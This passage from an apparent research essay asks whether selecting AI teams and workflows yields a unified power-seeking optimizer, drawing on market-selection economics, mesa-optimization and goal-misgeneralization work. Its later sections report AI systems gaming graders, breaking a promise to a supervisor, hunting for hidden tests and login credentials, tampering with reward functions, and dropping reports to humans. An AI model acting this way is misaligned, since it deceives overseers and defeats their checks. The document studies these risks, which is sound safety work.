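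In one modest sign of convergence, searches on many different metrics find programs that call the model repeatedly to produce several answers, criticize them or take a vote. AFlow found such a structure even when its developers had not supplied it as a building block. Extra calls help with many kinds of question, much as computing power is supposed to help with many goals. When Zhang, Niu and colleagues removed the cost penalty from their supernet, the cost per question rose by 37% on a programming benchmark and 49% on mathematics, while accuracy changed by less than one point.

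A search on accuracy alone can favour programs that use more resources, even when this brings almost no benefit. The search writes the extra calls into the programs, which do not try to obtain more while they run. Penalising computation removes much of the excess, which fits Drexler's view that a bounded objective with a penalty for resource use makes a system narrower.

### What would make the argument apply

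A longer horizon would matter most. If the metric were a company's profit over a year, and the workflow controlled a budget, hired contractors and rented computers, resources gained in January would help in June. A search could therefore favour workflows that accumulated resources or avoided being switched off. The searches described here could in principle use such a metric, but scoring each candidate would take a year unless the developers had a good simulation.

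If the search continued after deployment, the optimizing process would also no longer be separate from the system it produces. Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), already changes its own tools while it works on a task. Hu, Lu and Clune suggest that workflow search could use feedback from users to keep improving agents. If variants competed for use in the real world, selection would favour any trait that kept a variant in service, including traits that made it hard to replace.

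The third change would be to let the searcher edit itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine does not let its agents edit its outer loop, but Gödel Agent and Hyperagents make the procedure for modifying agents editable too. Edits that improve this procedure could make later rounds of search more effective. If the agents could also edit the code that scores them, changing the scoring might be the easiest way to get a high score. Avalon-M1's agents similarly found ways around their tasks.

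Workflows may be easier to inspect than trained weights. Hu, Lu and Clune, who ran the code in isolated containers and checked it by hand, point out that people can read it. But El and colleagues warn that complex systems are difficult to audit inside an automated design loop. Reading the code also reveals only how the calls fit together. If a frozen model already tends to seek power, a harmless-looking workflow could give it the tools and time to do so, even if the search didn't create that tendency.

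## Market selection and the firm as a profit maximizer

Workflow search keeps whichever system scores best, and economists have long described competition between firms similarly, with profit as the score. A firm, like a team, has members with different jobs and often different aims. The traditional argument is that competition removes unprofitable firms, so economists can treat each survivor as a single agent that maximizes profit, whatever its managers think they are doing. This closely resembles inferring that a team optimizes a metric because it was selected on that metric.

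### The as-if argument

The best-known version of the market selection argument comes from a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman, which Dutta and Radner (1999) quote in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*. Friedman held that firms behave "as if" they were rationally maximizing their expected returns. Firms that happen to act this way prosper and can expand, while others lose resources and need outside money to keep going. In his view, it doesn't matter how managers reach their decisions, because "natural selection" works on the results.

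Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already described the selection process in more detail. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will end up, although no traveller planned it. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though nobody has changed route.

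The same reasoning predicts how an industry will respond to higher wages. Suppose no firm adjusts its workforce. Firms that already use less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm then uses less labour. The industry seems to have adjusted sensibly even though no firm changed its workforce. Alchian therefore treated the "representative firm" as a set of statistics about a population rather than a description of any one firm.

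Alchian also drew a more modest conclusion than Friedman. A firm needs only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, so it just has to do better than its actual competitors. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he wrote. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary and mainstream economists both claim his paper as support for their views, and the mainstream reads it as a powerful defence of maximization. Alchian's text gives that mainstream reading limited support.

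### Luck, imitation and changing conditions

Some firms survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if players passed the game on to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. So a firm's long survival is not evidence of skill unless one knows how many firms started and what risks they took.

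Selection also has a lasting effect only if successful behaviour persists and spreads. For firms, Alchian's equivalent of genetic inheritance is imitation. Managers copy the markups, accounting ratios and advertising policies of successful firms, sometimes making mistakes that turn out to be useful innovations. But imitation is less reliable than inheritance, because a manager who doesn't know why a rival succeeded may copy the wrong habit.

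Trial and error can leave a firm stuck short of the best result. Alchian compares the firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. The two agents who kept waiting instead of pressing their buttons were stuck in the same way. If conditions keep changing, a firm also can't tell whether its last change helped, because it has nothing comparable to measure the result against.

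Competition changes the market in which firms are selected. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, quote an objection from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may depend on the state of the market. A rule that selection favours at first may therefore perform poorly later. For example, a firm may profit by undercutting expensive rivals, but it loses this advantage once most of its surviving rivals also charge low prices.

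### Betting on a 60/40 event

Models of financial markets show more exactly what selection favours. In one from Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, traders repeatedly bet on which of two events, A or B, will happen. One ticket pays a dollar if A happens, and another pays a dollar if B happens. Suppose A has a 60% probability in every round. One trader puts 60% of each stake on A and 40% on B, and another divides it equally.

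The price of each ticket is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. If the two traders are equally rich, the A ticket costs 55 cents and the B ticket 45 cents. The table shows how much each trader's stake grows or shrinks.

| Event | 60/40 trader | 50/50 trader | Change in the first trader's relative wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (probability 60%) | × 1.09 | × 0.91 | × 1.2 |
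| B (probability 40%) | × 0.89 | × 1.11 | × 0.8 |

The prices change as wealth moves between the traders, but the last column stays the same. The logarithm of the first trader's relative wealth therefore rises by an average of

0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round, which doubles that trader's relative wealth about every 34 rounds. Eventually the 60/40 trader owns nearly everything, and the A ticket costs about 60 cents.

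A trader who maximizes expected profit instead puts everything on A, because at the opening prices a dollar spent on A tickets returns $1.09 on average, while a dollar spent on B tickets returns 89 cents. If prices stayed the same, the trader's *expected* wealth after ten rounds would be 2.4 times the original stake. But the trader loses everything the first time B happens. The chance that A happens in all ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the high average comes entirely from that case, in which the stake grows almost 400-fold.

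Selection in this market therefore favours the rule with the highest long-run growth rate, which differs from the rule with the highest expected profit. Someone who assumed the survivors maximized expected profit would mispredict their bets.

The market as a whole acts like a single reasoner in one respect. A statistician could treat each trader's belief about how likely A is as a theory, and update the probability of each theory after every round. Blume and Easley show that the traders' shares of wealth change in exactly the same way as those probabilities. The market price therefore adjusts to the evidence even though none of the traders learns anything. The match is exact because the traders in this example save at the same rate and have logarithmic utility, meaning that they value equal percentage gains equally.

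This is a rigorous case of selection giving a group an ability that its members lack. But the ability is a kind of learning, and the market has no goal that the learning serves. The market also can't do better than its best member. If the only traders divided their stakes 50/50 and 70/30, the 50/50 traders would slowly win, because their split is slightly closer to 60/40 on the relevant measure. The price of the A ticket would then settle at 50 cents, which is too cheap.

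More generally, Blume and Easley give each trader a *survival index*,

s = log β − I,

where β is the discount factor, which measures patience, and I measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones. I is zero for the 60/40 trader and about 0.020 for the 50/50 trader. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. In the example, β is also the fraction of wealth that a trader saves each round. If the 60/40 trader saves 95% and the 50/50 trader saves 98%, their indices are about −0.051 and −0.040, so the trader with the wrong probabilities takes over.

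This formula belongs to a line of results that includes work by Blume and Easley in 1992 and by Alvaro Sandroni in 2000. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives in complete markets, where traders can insure against every possible outcome. A very cautious trader and a bolder one can both survive if they are equally accurate and patient. *The Market Organism* excludes traders who would risk everything on one bet. Survival in a complete market therefore reveals little about what traders want, apart from how patient they are. In incomplete markets, attitudes to risk can matter too, and traders with accurate beliefs are not guaranteed an advantage.

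### Profit maximizers that go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner found a similar gap between profit and survival among firms. In their model, a firm's random earnings raise or lower its capital, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. The manager chooses how much to pay out to investors and, in the general version, how much risk to take. Profit means the expected total of payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest.

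Extra capital protects the firm against a run of losses, but each additional dollar protects it less than the one before, and beyond some level investors would rather have the dollar now. A profit-maximizing firm therefore pays out nothing while its capital is below a certain ceiling and pays out everything above it. Because its capital never exceeds the ceiling, a long enough run of losses will eventually ruin it. Dutta and Radner proved that this happens with probability 1 and that the firm's expected lifetime is finite.

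Other firms can last forever. If a firm starts with capital y, earns m a year on average with variance s, and pays out a constant w that is less than m, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s).

Suppose two firms each earn $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 5%. The model's profit-maximizing ceiling is then about $8.4 million, and both firms start with that much capital.

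| | Profit maximizer | Firm that pays out $0.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting forever | 0 | 88% |
| Value to investors | $20 million | $9.4 million |

The second firm survives by keeping money that its investors would prefer to have. Investors will refuse to fund it only if they can do better elsewhere. If the most productive opportunities are scarce, the market rate of return is lower than the best firms could offer, so their managers can meet it without maximizing profit. According to Dutta and Radner, the selection argument works only if others can copy the best firm instantly and without limit.

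If one firm of each kind entered the market every year, the cautious firms would accumulate while the profit maximizers eventually failed. After a thousand years there would be about 880 cautious firms and 120 profit maximizers. But a profit maximizer in this example lasts about 120 years on average, so the theorem is little help in predicting which firms will be around in a few decades. Takeovers might also stop managers from hoarding capital. Dutta and Radner did not settle what happens when firms compete for customers as well as investors, but their early results suggested that such competition would guarantee neither the survival of profit maximizers nor their failure.

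The model still matters for the power-seeking argument. The market supposedly selects for profit, but it also selects for survival, and a reserve of capital helps any firm survive. The firms that last are therefore those that accumulate more resources than profit requires. AI systems that competed for years to stay in service might face similar pressure, even if their official metric did not reward holding resources.

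### When profit maximizers win

Profit maximizers do better if bad luck cannot bankrupt them. Blume and Easley's 2002 paper describes an economy where everyone foresees future prices correctly and firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. If two owners are equally patient and one's firm consistently earns a higher return, that firm drives out the other. For example, if both firms reinvest everything and one earns 10% a year while the other earns 8%, the first doubles in size relative to the second about every 38 years.

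Even then, the economy need not behave as standard theory predicts. As some firms grow and produce more, prices change, which alters other firms' profitability. Blume and Easley construct examples where output moves in cycles or chaotically. Every surviving firm maximizes profit, yet a different allocation of resources could make some people better off and nobody worse off. Selection can thus make each surviving firm an optimizer without optimizing the economy as a whole, which is the reverse of what the single-optimizer claim describes.

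The market selection argument still fails when a capital market is added. If all investors predict profits correctly, firms that don't maximize profit never receive funding, so selection has no such firms to remove. If investors disagree, some with mistaken expectations may grow richer and keep funding these firms indefinitely.

Blume and Easley quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who wrote that if survival is the reason to believe in profit maximization, "then we should postulate that basis itself". For an AI team produced by selection, this would mean studying what the selection process rewarded and removed, instead of assuming that the team maximizes the official metric.

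### An economy of AI agents

Researchers have now built markets that select AI agents directly. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a population of agents virtual money and let them bid for the right to act. All the agents use the same frozen model and differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent has one prompt that determines when it is eligible to act and another that determines what it does. At each step, the eligible agent with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects the reward for the task.

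Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier bid 2, 4 and 7, and a correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives if the answer is correct | Profit if correct | Profit if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 4 | +2 | +2 |
| Executor | 4 | 7 | +3 | +3 |
| Verifier | 7 | 10 | +3 | −7 |

The planner and the executor make a profit even if the answer is wrong. But if wrong answers continue, verifiers that bid 7 go bankrupt, and the executor then receives less from whichever agent acts next. Losses therefore spread backwards to earlier agents over many tasks, as profits do, which makes the market a solution to credit assignment.

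Agents also pay rent, and those that run out of money leave the population. A language model writes prompts for their replacements, either by varying a rich agent's prompt or correcting a bankrupt one's. When a newcomer first becomes eligible, it bids slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial. Its bid never changes after that, so agents can't adjust their bids to make more money. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, but the fixed rule worked best.

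The experiments compared these "partial" agents, each with a limited role or set of tools, with a "complete" agent that could do the whole task. On a mathematics benchmark, the population's average accuracy was 43.9%, which is worse than the 51.9% of a complete agent using the same model. In the best run, the population's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0%. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, repeats the best-run figures and the complete agent's 51.9%.

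The results on financial research were stronger, and Qi and colleagues also tested what happened when they removed parts of the market.

| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No new agents based on rich ones | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No new agents based on bankrupt ones | 26.0% | 40.0% |

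Replacing failed agents with corrected versions mattered most, and the auctions mattered least. The system therefore depends heavily on a language model that can diagnose a failure and write a better prompt, an advantage Alchian's random travellers lacked.

The market still had many specialists after Qi and colleagues added a generalist with access to all the financial tools, so it did not become a single agent. The generalist multiplied briefly before shrinking back to one copy, while some kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) found that, in a simulated market for news, specialists using a small model achieved 82% of the accuracy gain that a larger model offered, at about a tenth of the total cost.

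For step 1 of the power-seeking argument, *Economy of Minds* is an intermediate case. Agents' only outside income is task rewards, but no procedure compares whole populations and keeps the best one. Selection instead acts on each agent's own account balance. Qi and colleagues prove that surviving bids approach the value of the best available agent. They also prove that a market whose auctions always pick a nearly best agent performs almost as well as a central coordinator choosing among the same agents.

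These theorems depend on conditions much like those identified by critics of the as-if argument. The same situations must recur, payoffs must stay stable, and nearly ideal newcomers must keep having a chance to appear. Stable payoffs are doubtful while the population is changing, because each agent's income depends on what the next agent bids. The second theorem also assumes that auctions already choose well, so it isn't evidence that they do. The average mathematics score suggests the market was still some way from the best result in that test.

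Under some conditions, selection could shift from individuals to groups. Qi and colleagues show that an agent that bids more than its actions are worth will eventually go bankrupt if it acts alone. But payments within a group of colluding agents cancel out, so the group's survival depends on whether it gains or loses money in its dealings with outsiders. A cartel that at least breaks even can persist and may become a monopoly.

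## The training process and the system it produces

A training process picks a joint policy by its score, but the resulting team may not be trying to maximize that score. Similarly, a market can select firms by profit even if none of the survivors is trying to maximize profit. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument concern the training process, while Step 4 concerns what the trained team does when nobody is scoring it. People use the word "optimizer" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a claim about the process for a claim about the team.

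### Bottle caps, missiles and chess programs

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan (2018) argues against the definition that a system optimizes for a goal if the goal fares better than it would without the system. A bottle cap fits this definition because it keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't optimizing anything. Its designer did the optimizing by comparing possible caps. Filan considers agency a fact about a system's inner workings, so good results alone can't establish it.

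The definition also excludes some systems that are optimizing, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a coding agent plans carefully and fixes a bug that a teammate would otherwise have fixed. Removing the agent would change nothing, even though it was optimizing. Difference rewards, which compare the team's score with and without a member's action, therefore measure what the member contributed but not whether it was trying to raise the score.

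*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient training qualifies because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces may or may not qualify. If it does, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

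The objective an agent learns can differ from the reward used to train it. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would earn the full reward. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, only an agent that looks for doors would earn it. The reward no longer affects the agent's behaviour after training, so what it does in that building depends on which objective it learned.

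Drexler pointed out that finding *some* objective that fits a system's behaviour proves little. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

Demski (2019) replied in *Selection vs Control* that their definition leaves out an important kind of optimization. A *selection* process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs the best, while a *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer towards its target as it flies, and may do so with fixed formulas, without comparing any plans. Plants also achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent search. A chess program combines the two, since it plays each game once but searches through possible moves before each turn.

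The distinction matters for safety because a system that does no search can still steer strongly toward harmful outcomes. Demski thinks such a system could be severely misaligned, though it would not carefully plan to betray its overseers. Demski was unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of thing or two ways of analysing the same thing.

Workflow search selects among scripts, but the winning script gets only one attempt at each new question. Avalon-M1's training likewise compares many attempts at a task, but a team usually makes only one attempt at a real task. The team may still do some selection itself, for instance when a reviewer chooses between two drafts. Finding out whether it does, and by what standard, requires examining the team itself rather than how it was made.

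### Reward as a training signal

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* applies this point to reinforcement learning. Because the reward only multiplies the update, it strengthens whatever computations led to a high score, whether or not they involved thinking about reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it skipped the pizza to collect the reward. Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that primarily value reward for its own sake. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't plan with a model of the world.

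In a reply that starts from that limit, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Systems that plan are the clearest cases. The board-game program AlphaZero searches through possible moves during play and favours those likely to win. Its training also rewarded winning, so the trained system contains the score it was trained on, which its designers built in.

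A second reply, which Turner has largely accepted, is that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step. The 2022 essay had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before an agent knew what reward was. Language models have also read that clever AIs chase reward, and might act out the stereotype. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

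Turner also separates reward optimization from *specification gaming*, which means finding an unintended way to do well on a task. The Avalon-M1 agent that stored compiler results in a table gamed its specification but showed no sign of wanting the number itself. As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Such tampering is only the most blatant form of reward optimization. An agent could also take ordinary actions because they earn reward, and Turner grants that nobody knew how to test reliably for that motive.

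The distinction affects what step 4 predicts for a team. A team that games specifications will look for shortcuts in its assigned tasks, while one that values the score itself has a reason to protect whatever produces the score, on any task. Protecting the source of the score is much closer to the power-seeking in the argument.

### Learning the wrong goal

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used the CoinRun game described earlier to demonstrate *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but doesn't pursue the goal it appeared to have learned. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

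Rohin Shah and colleagues published an example in the same year that is closer to teamwork. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It trained beside an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it lost reward by doing so.

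These agents were small networks that had never read about reward, so they are a poor guide to what a language model can represent. But large models still carry habits learned in training over to new tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes computer tasks that opened on a login screen without supplying a password, where training accidentally rewarded guessing one. In new tasks with a login screen, Mythos 5.1 looked for credentials every time. Every other Claude model in the comparison did too, so this one training run can't be the whole cause.

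Sometimes the reward already includes a stand-in for the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that people who write reward functions often mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. Avalon-M1's penalty for unfilled places is an example, since the developers presumably care about good work, not headcount. A CEO agent that learned to value hiring for its own sake would have learned the reward quite accurately, because the reward itself favors hiring.

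### Four kinds of trained team

A team with a planner, a coder and a tester might be trained on the number of hidden tests its programs pass. The training record would be compatible with at least four descriptions of the finished team.

In a team with fixed routines, each member responds to familiar situations in familiar ways, and no member compares options while the team works. The optimal players of the CHSH game, who always choose 0, are an extreme case.

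*Members that pursue the score.* Each one asks what will get the program through the tests, and acts on the answer.

Training can produce a team whose members each pursue a local stand-in for the team's metric. For example, the planner may aim for a tidy plan, the coder for the tester's approval, and the tester for finding bugs, because these aims together produced high scores in training.

The search is spread across the team. One member proposes, another objects, and a third combines what is left. Together they compare programs by how likely each is to pass, though no member makes that comparison alone.

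The four can look identical until something changes. The predictions below assume that nobody retrains the team.

| Kind of team | The metric changes | A partner changes | The environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routines | Behaviour stays the same | Coordination fails if the newcomer has other habits | The routine continues, even where it no longer helps |
| Members pursue the score | Members who learn of the change switch to the new metric | They try to adapt to the newcomer | They look for new ways to score, including shortcuts |
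| Members pursue local stand-ins | Behaviour stays the same while the stand-ins are still achievable | Each keeps its own aim, and the aims may now clash | They pursue the stand-ins skilfully, even at the score's expense |
| The search is spread across the team | The team switches if the change reaches the point where it compares options | The search survives if the newcomer fills the same role | The team can find solutions that no member would have found |

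After training, only the second and fourth kinds support the single-optimizer claim. The fourth fits the claim's wording best because the team as a whole does the optimizing. The second is a group of optimizers that share a goal, and it could be just as dangerous. The other two kinds can also be dangerous, but the theorems about optimal policies are little help in predicting how those systems will behave in a new situation.

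Real teams are probably mixtures of these kinds, and the earlier results show signs of different kinds in different teams. The Hanabi players who lost half their points when paired with strangers behaved like the first kind. So did the generator and evaluator in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, where a fixed rule could replace the trained evaluator in the larger models. Avalon-M1's agents resembled the second kind when they found new shortcuts after developers blocked the old ones. They also resembled the third, because they lost the habit of reporting to humans but showed no aim of avoiding oversight.

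The prediction about the metric is harder to test than it looks. If a team carries on as before when the metric changes, it may be running a fixed routine, or its members may not know or believe that the metric has changed. A good test therefore has to convince the members of the change.

### Organisms and colonies

Evolution is the best-studied case of a selection process that sometimes produces optimizers. Roughly, natural selection favours organisms that pass on more copies of their genes, but most organisms don't try to do this. A plant grows towards light because that response helped its ancestors, and it will grow towards a lamp in a cellar just as readily. Hubinger and colleagues add that humans do plan, but seldom with the aim of spreading their genes. People who decide not to have children, for example, are using an evolved ability to plan in a way that passes on fewer copies of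 their genes.

Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy that doesn't hold up under close examination. One difference favours the single-optimizer claim. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it, whereas language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

Biologists have also asked when a whole *group*, such as an ant colony, counts as a maximizing agent. The usual tool is the Price equation, which for groups of equal size and faithful inheritance is

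w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[cov(w, z)].

Here w is an individual's number of offspring, z is 1 for individuals that help and 0 for the rest, and W and Z are the averages of w and z in each group. The left side is the average number of offspring times the change in the share of helpers. On the right, the first term compares groups with one another, and the second compares individuals within each group, then averages over groups.

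Suppose a helper gives up one offspring to give each of the group's ten members, including itself, half an offspring on average. Members of a group made up entirely of helpers each have four more offspring than members of a group with none. But within a mixed group, each helper has one fewer offspring than each non-helper. If groups form at random, a helper gets only half an offspring back from its own help, so helping dies out. If each group consists of clones, its members are all alike, so the second term is zero and helping spreads.

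Gardner and Grafen proved in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) that a group can be formally treated as a maximizing agent only if selection within it is negligible. Clonal groups and groups that completely suppress internal competition meet this condition. Partly suppressing competition is not enough. Worker bees keep order in the colony by eating one another's eggs, but Gardner and Grafen don't count this policing as an adaptation of the colony, because it evolves where conflict remains.

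In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha uses "unity of purpose" for a similar condition, in which all of an agent's evolved traits serve one overall goal. He also distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent, which can be useful if the organism has unity of purpose, and treating natural selection itself as one, as when people say that "Mother Nature" chose a trait. He is far more sceptical of the second. Crediting a team with the aims of its training process is much the same mistake.

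Jointly trained teams come fairly close to meeting the biological condition. A fully shared reward removes the counterpart of the second term, because no member can gain at a teammate's expense, and Avalon-M1's agents are also clones. This supports step 1. *Economy of Minds* is different because its agents compete with each other for money. OpenAI Five was in between for most of its training, because each hero still learned partly from its own score.

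But the biological result is about what selection favours, not how the group works internally. A honeybee colony can look well designed for reproduction even though each bee follows fairly simple rules, and no bee needs to know how well the colony is doing. So a team that fully satisfies Gardner and Grafen's condition could still be any of the four kinds.

### Do trained models aim at their graders?

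Since 2025, researchers have been able to study the second kind of pursuit directly in language models, because the models often write down their reasoning. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some models searched for files such as "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and counted how often the model's reasoning referred to scoring or oversight outside the task's scenario. These references became more frequent during training, on tests of both alignment and capability. On alignment tests, the model wrote that its alignment was being tested in 2% of samples at first and 20.6% later, although training had included no such tests. In at least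 one test the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning did not explain the rise.

A model can reason about a grader without obeying it. In one test, the model's stated intentions became much more concerned with reward, but its rate of misconduct ended up about where it began. Successful cheating in the training environments also remained very rare. A critical commentary, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether the transcripts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published show reasoning about a grader.

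Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested behaviour instead of words. They changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its actions followed:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, implying that the grader prefers one thing and that users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite.
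2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compared how often each copy did the thing in question.

The documents contrast the grader's preferences with someone else's because a model told only about the grader's might assume that users shared them, and comply to please users. Most of the preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, though the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

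During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader, while its preferences among the other parties changed little. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests, and results were mixed in the other two. The most striking result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the model believes the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
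|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, so that belief made little difference. It behaved better when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. This is partly reassuring, but it is also worrying because the model's honesty seems to depend on who it thinks is grading. Training that rewards cheating strengthened the effect of beliefs about the grader. In an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and in Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15.

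This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to pursue the score. It doesn't refute Turner's prediction, because that would take a model that chooses reward over the task in more than 70% of varied cases and also tries to influence the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as pursuing the score if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, even if it pleases the grader only as a means to another goal. Their o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, unlike the models people use.

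Anthropic reported milder findings in a June 2026 system card, after examining a version of Claude Mythos 5 with a tool that translates a network's internal activity into words. In some coding environments, awareness of a grader was common, mostly unspoken, and grew during training. It was usually a passive belief that someone would grade the work. Suppressing it lowered the model's reward, so it did affect behaviour, but the changes researchers saw were mainly in presentation, such as fewer announcements that the model had followed instructions. They also found little of this awareness in ordinary use within the company.

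The trend isn't uniform either. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 already mentioned a grader in most long coding episodes when reinforcement learning began, and that the rate then stayed about level. The rate was about 5% in environments meant to train good conduct. The model tried to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly a fifth of episodes on one set of coding environments, but successful cheating earned a reward in only about 0.06% of episodes on a related set. Forkast (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found GPT-5.6 Sol writing about being tested for alignment in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Lower figures could mean that a model thinks about its graders less, or only that it mentions them less often.

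All these experiments studied single models. If the model behind a team like Avalon-M1 tracks its grader, every role inherits the tendency, which makes the second kind of team more likely. Such a team's behavior outside training is less clear. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker without a grader has no definite goal, but warn that an extreme one might try to seize control of the reward process.

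Members could also differ in what they treat as the grader. A specialist whose work goes only to the CEO agent may treat the CEO as its grader and learn to impress it. It would then seek approval as strongly as any model in these experiments, but from the CEO, whose approval is only a proxy for the team's score.

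## Tests of whether a group acts as one agent

A specialist that tries to please the CEO agent may write the same reports in training as one that pursues the team's score. To find out whether a team has a goal as a group, researchers can change its situation and see how it responds, or look for patterns in its behaviour that separate agents would be unlikely to produce. Four existing tests could help:

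| Test | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | A model of the members, and the effects of many changes to their situation | How well a model with one decision-maker predicts the group's responses |
| Goal-directedness | The group's policy, a candidate goal and a way to run other policies | A score for how well the goal predicts the group's behaviour |
| Information decomposition | A record of every member's actions over time | How much the members predict together that none predicts alone |
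| Revealed preference | The group's choices and the options it turned down | Whether a single ranking could explain every choice |

### Replacing the group with one decision-maker

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as one agent if a simpler model with a single rational decision-maker predicts how the group responds to interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to part of the system, such as its rewards.

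The test starts with a detailed causal model, which specifies how each member's policy depends on its circumstances and on the other members. In the simpler model, one decision-maker with one utility function replaces the group. Two translation rules connect the models: τ converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simpler one, and ω does the same for interventions. The simpler model is a valid *causal abstraction* if

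P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P(V* after intervention ω(y))

for every intervention y that ω can translate, where V and V* are the outcomes in the detailed and simpler models. One can then make a change in either model and get the same probabilities.

The main example is *actor-critic* learning. An actor chooses actions to get a high prediction from a critic, and the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately, so neither maximizes the reward itself. Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 70% of the time and action 0 only 20% of the time. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9, and the bad state with probability 0.1. The critic learns to predict 0.66 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the critic learns to predict 0.34 for action 1 and 0.74 for action 0, and the actor switches to action 0.

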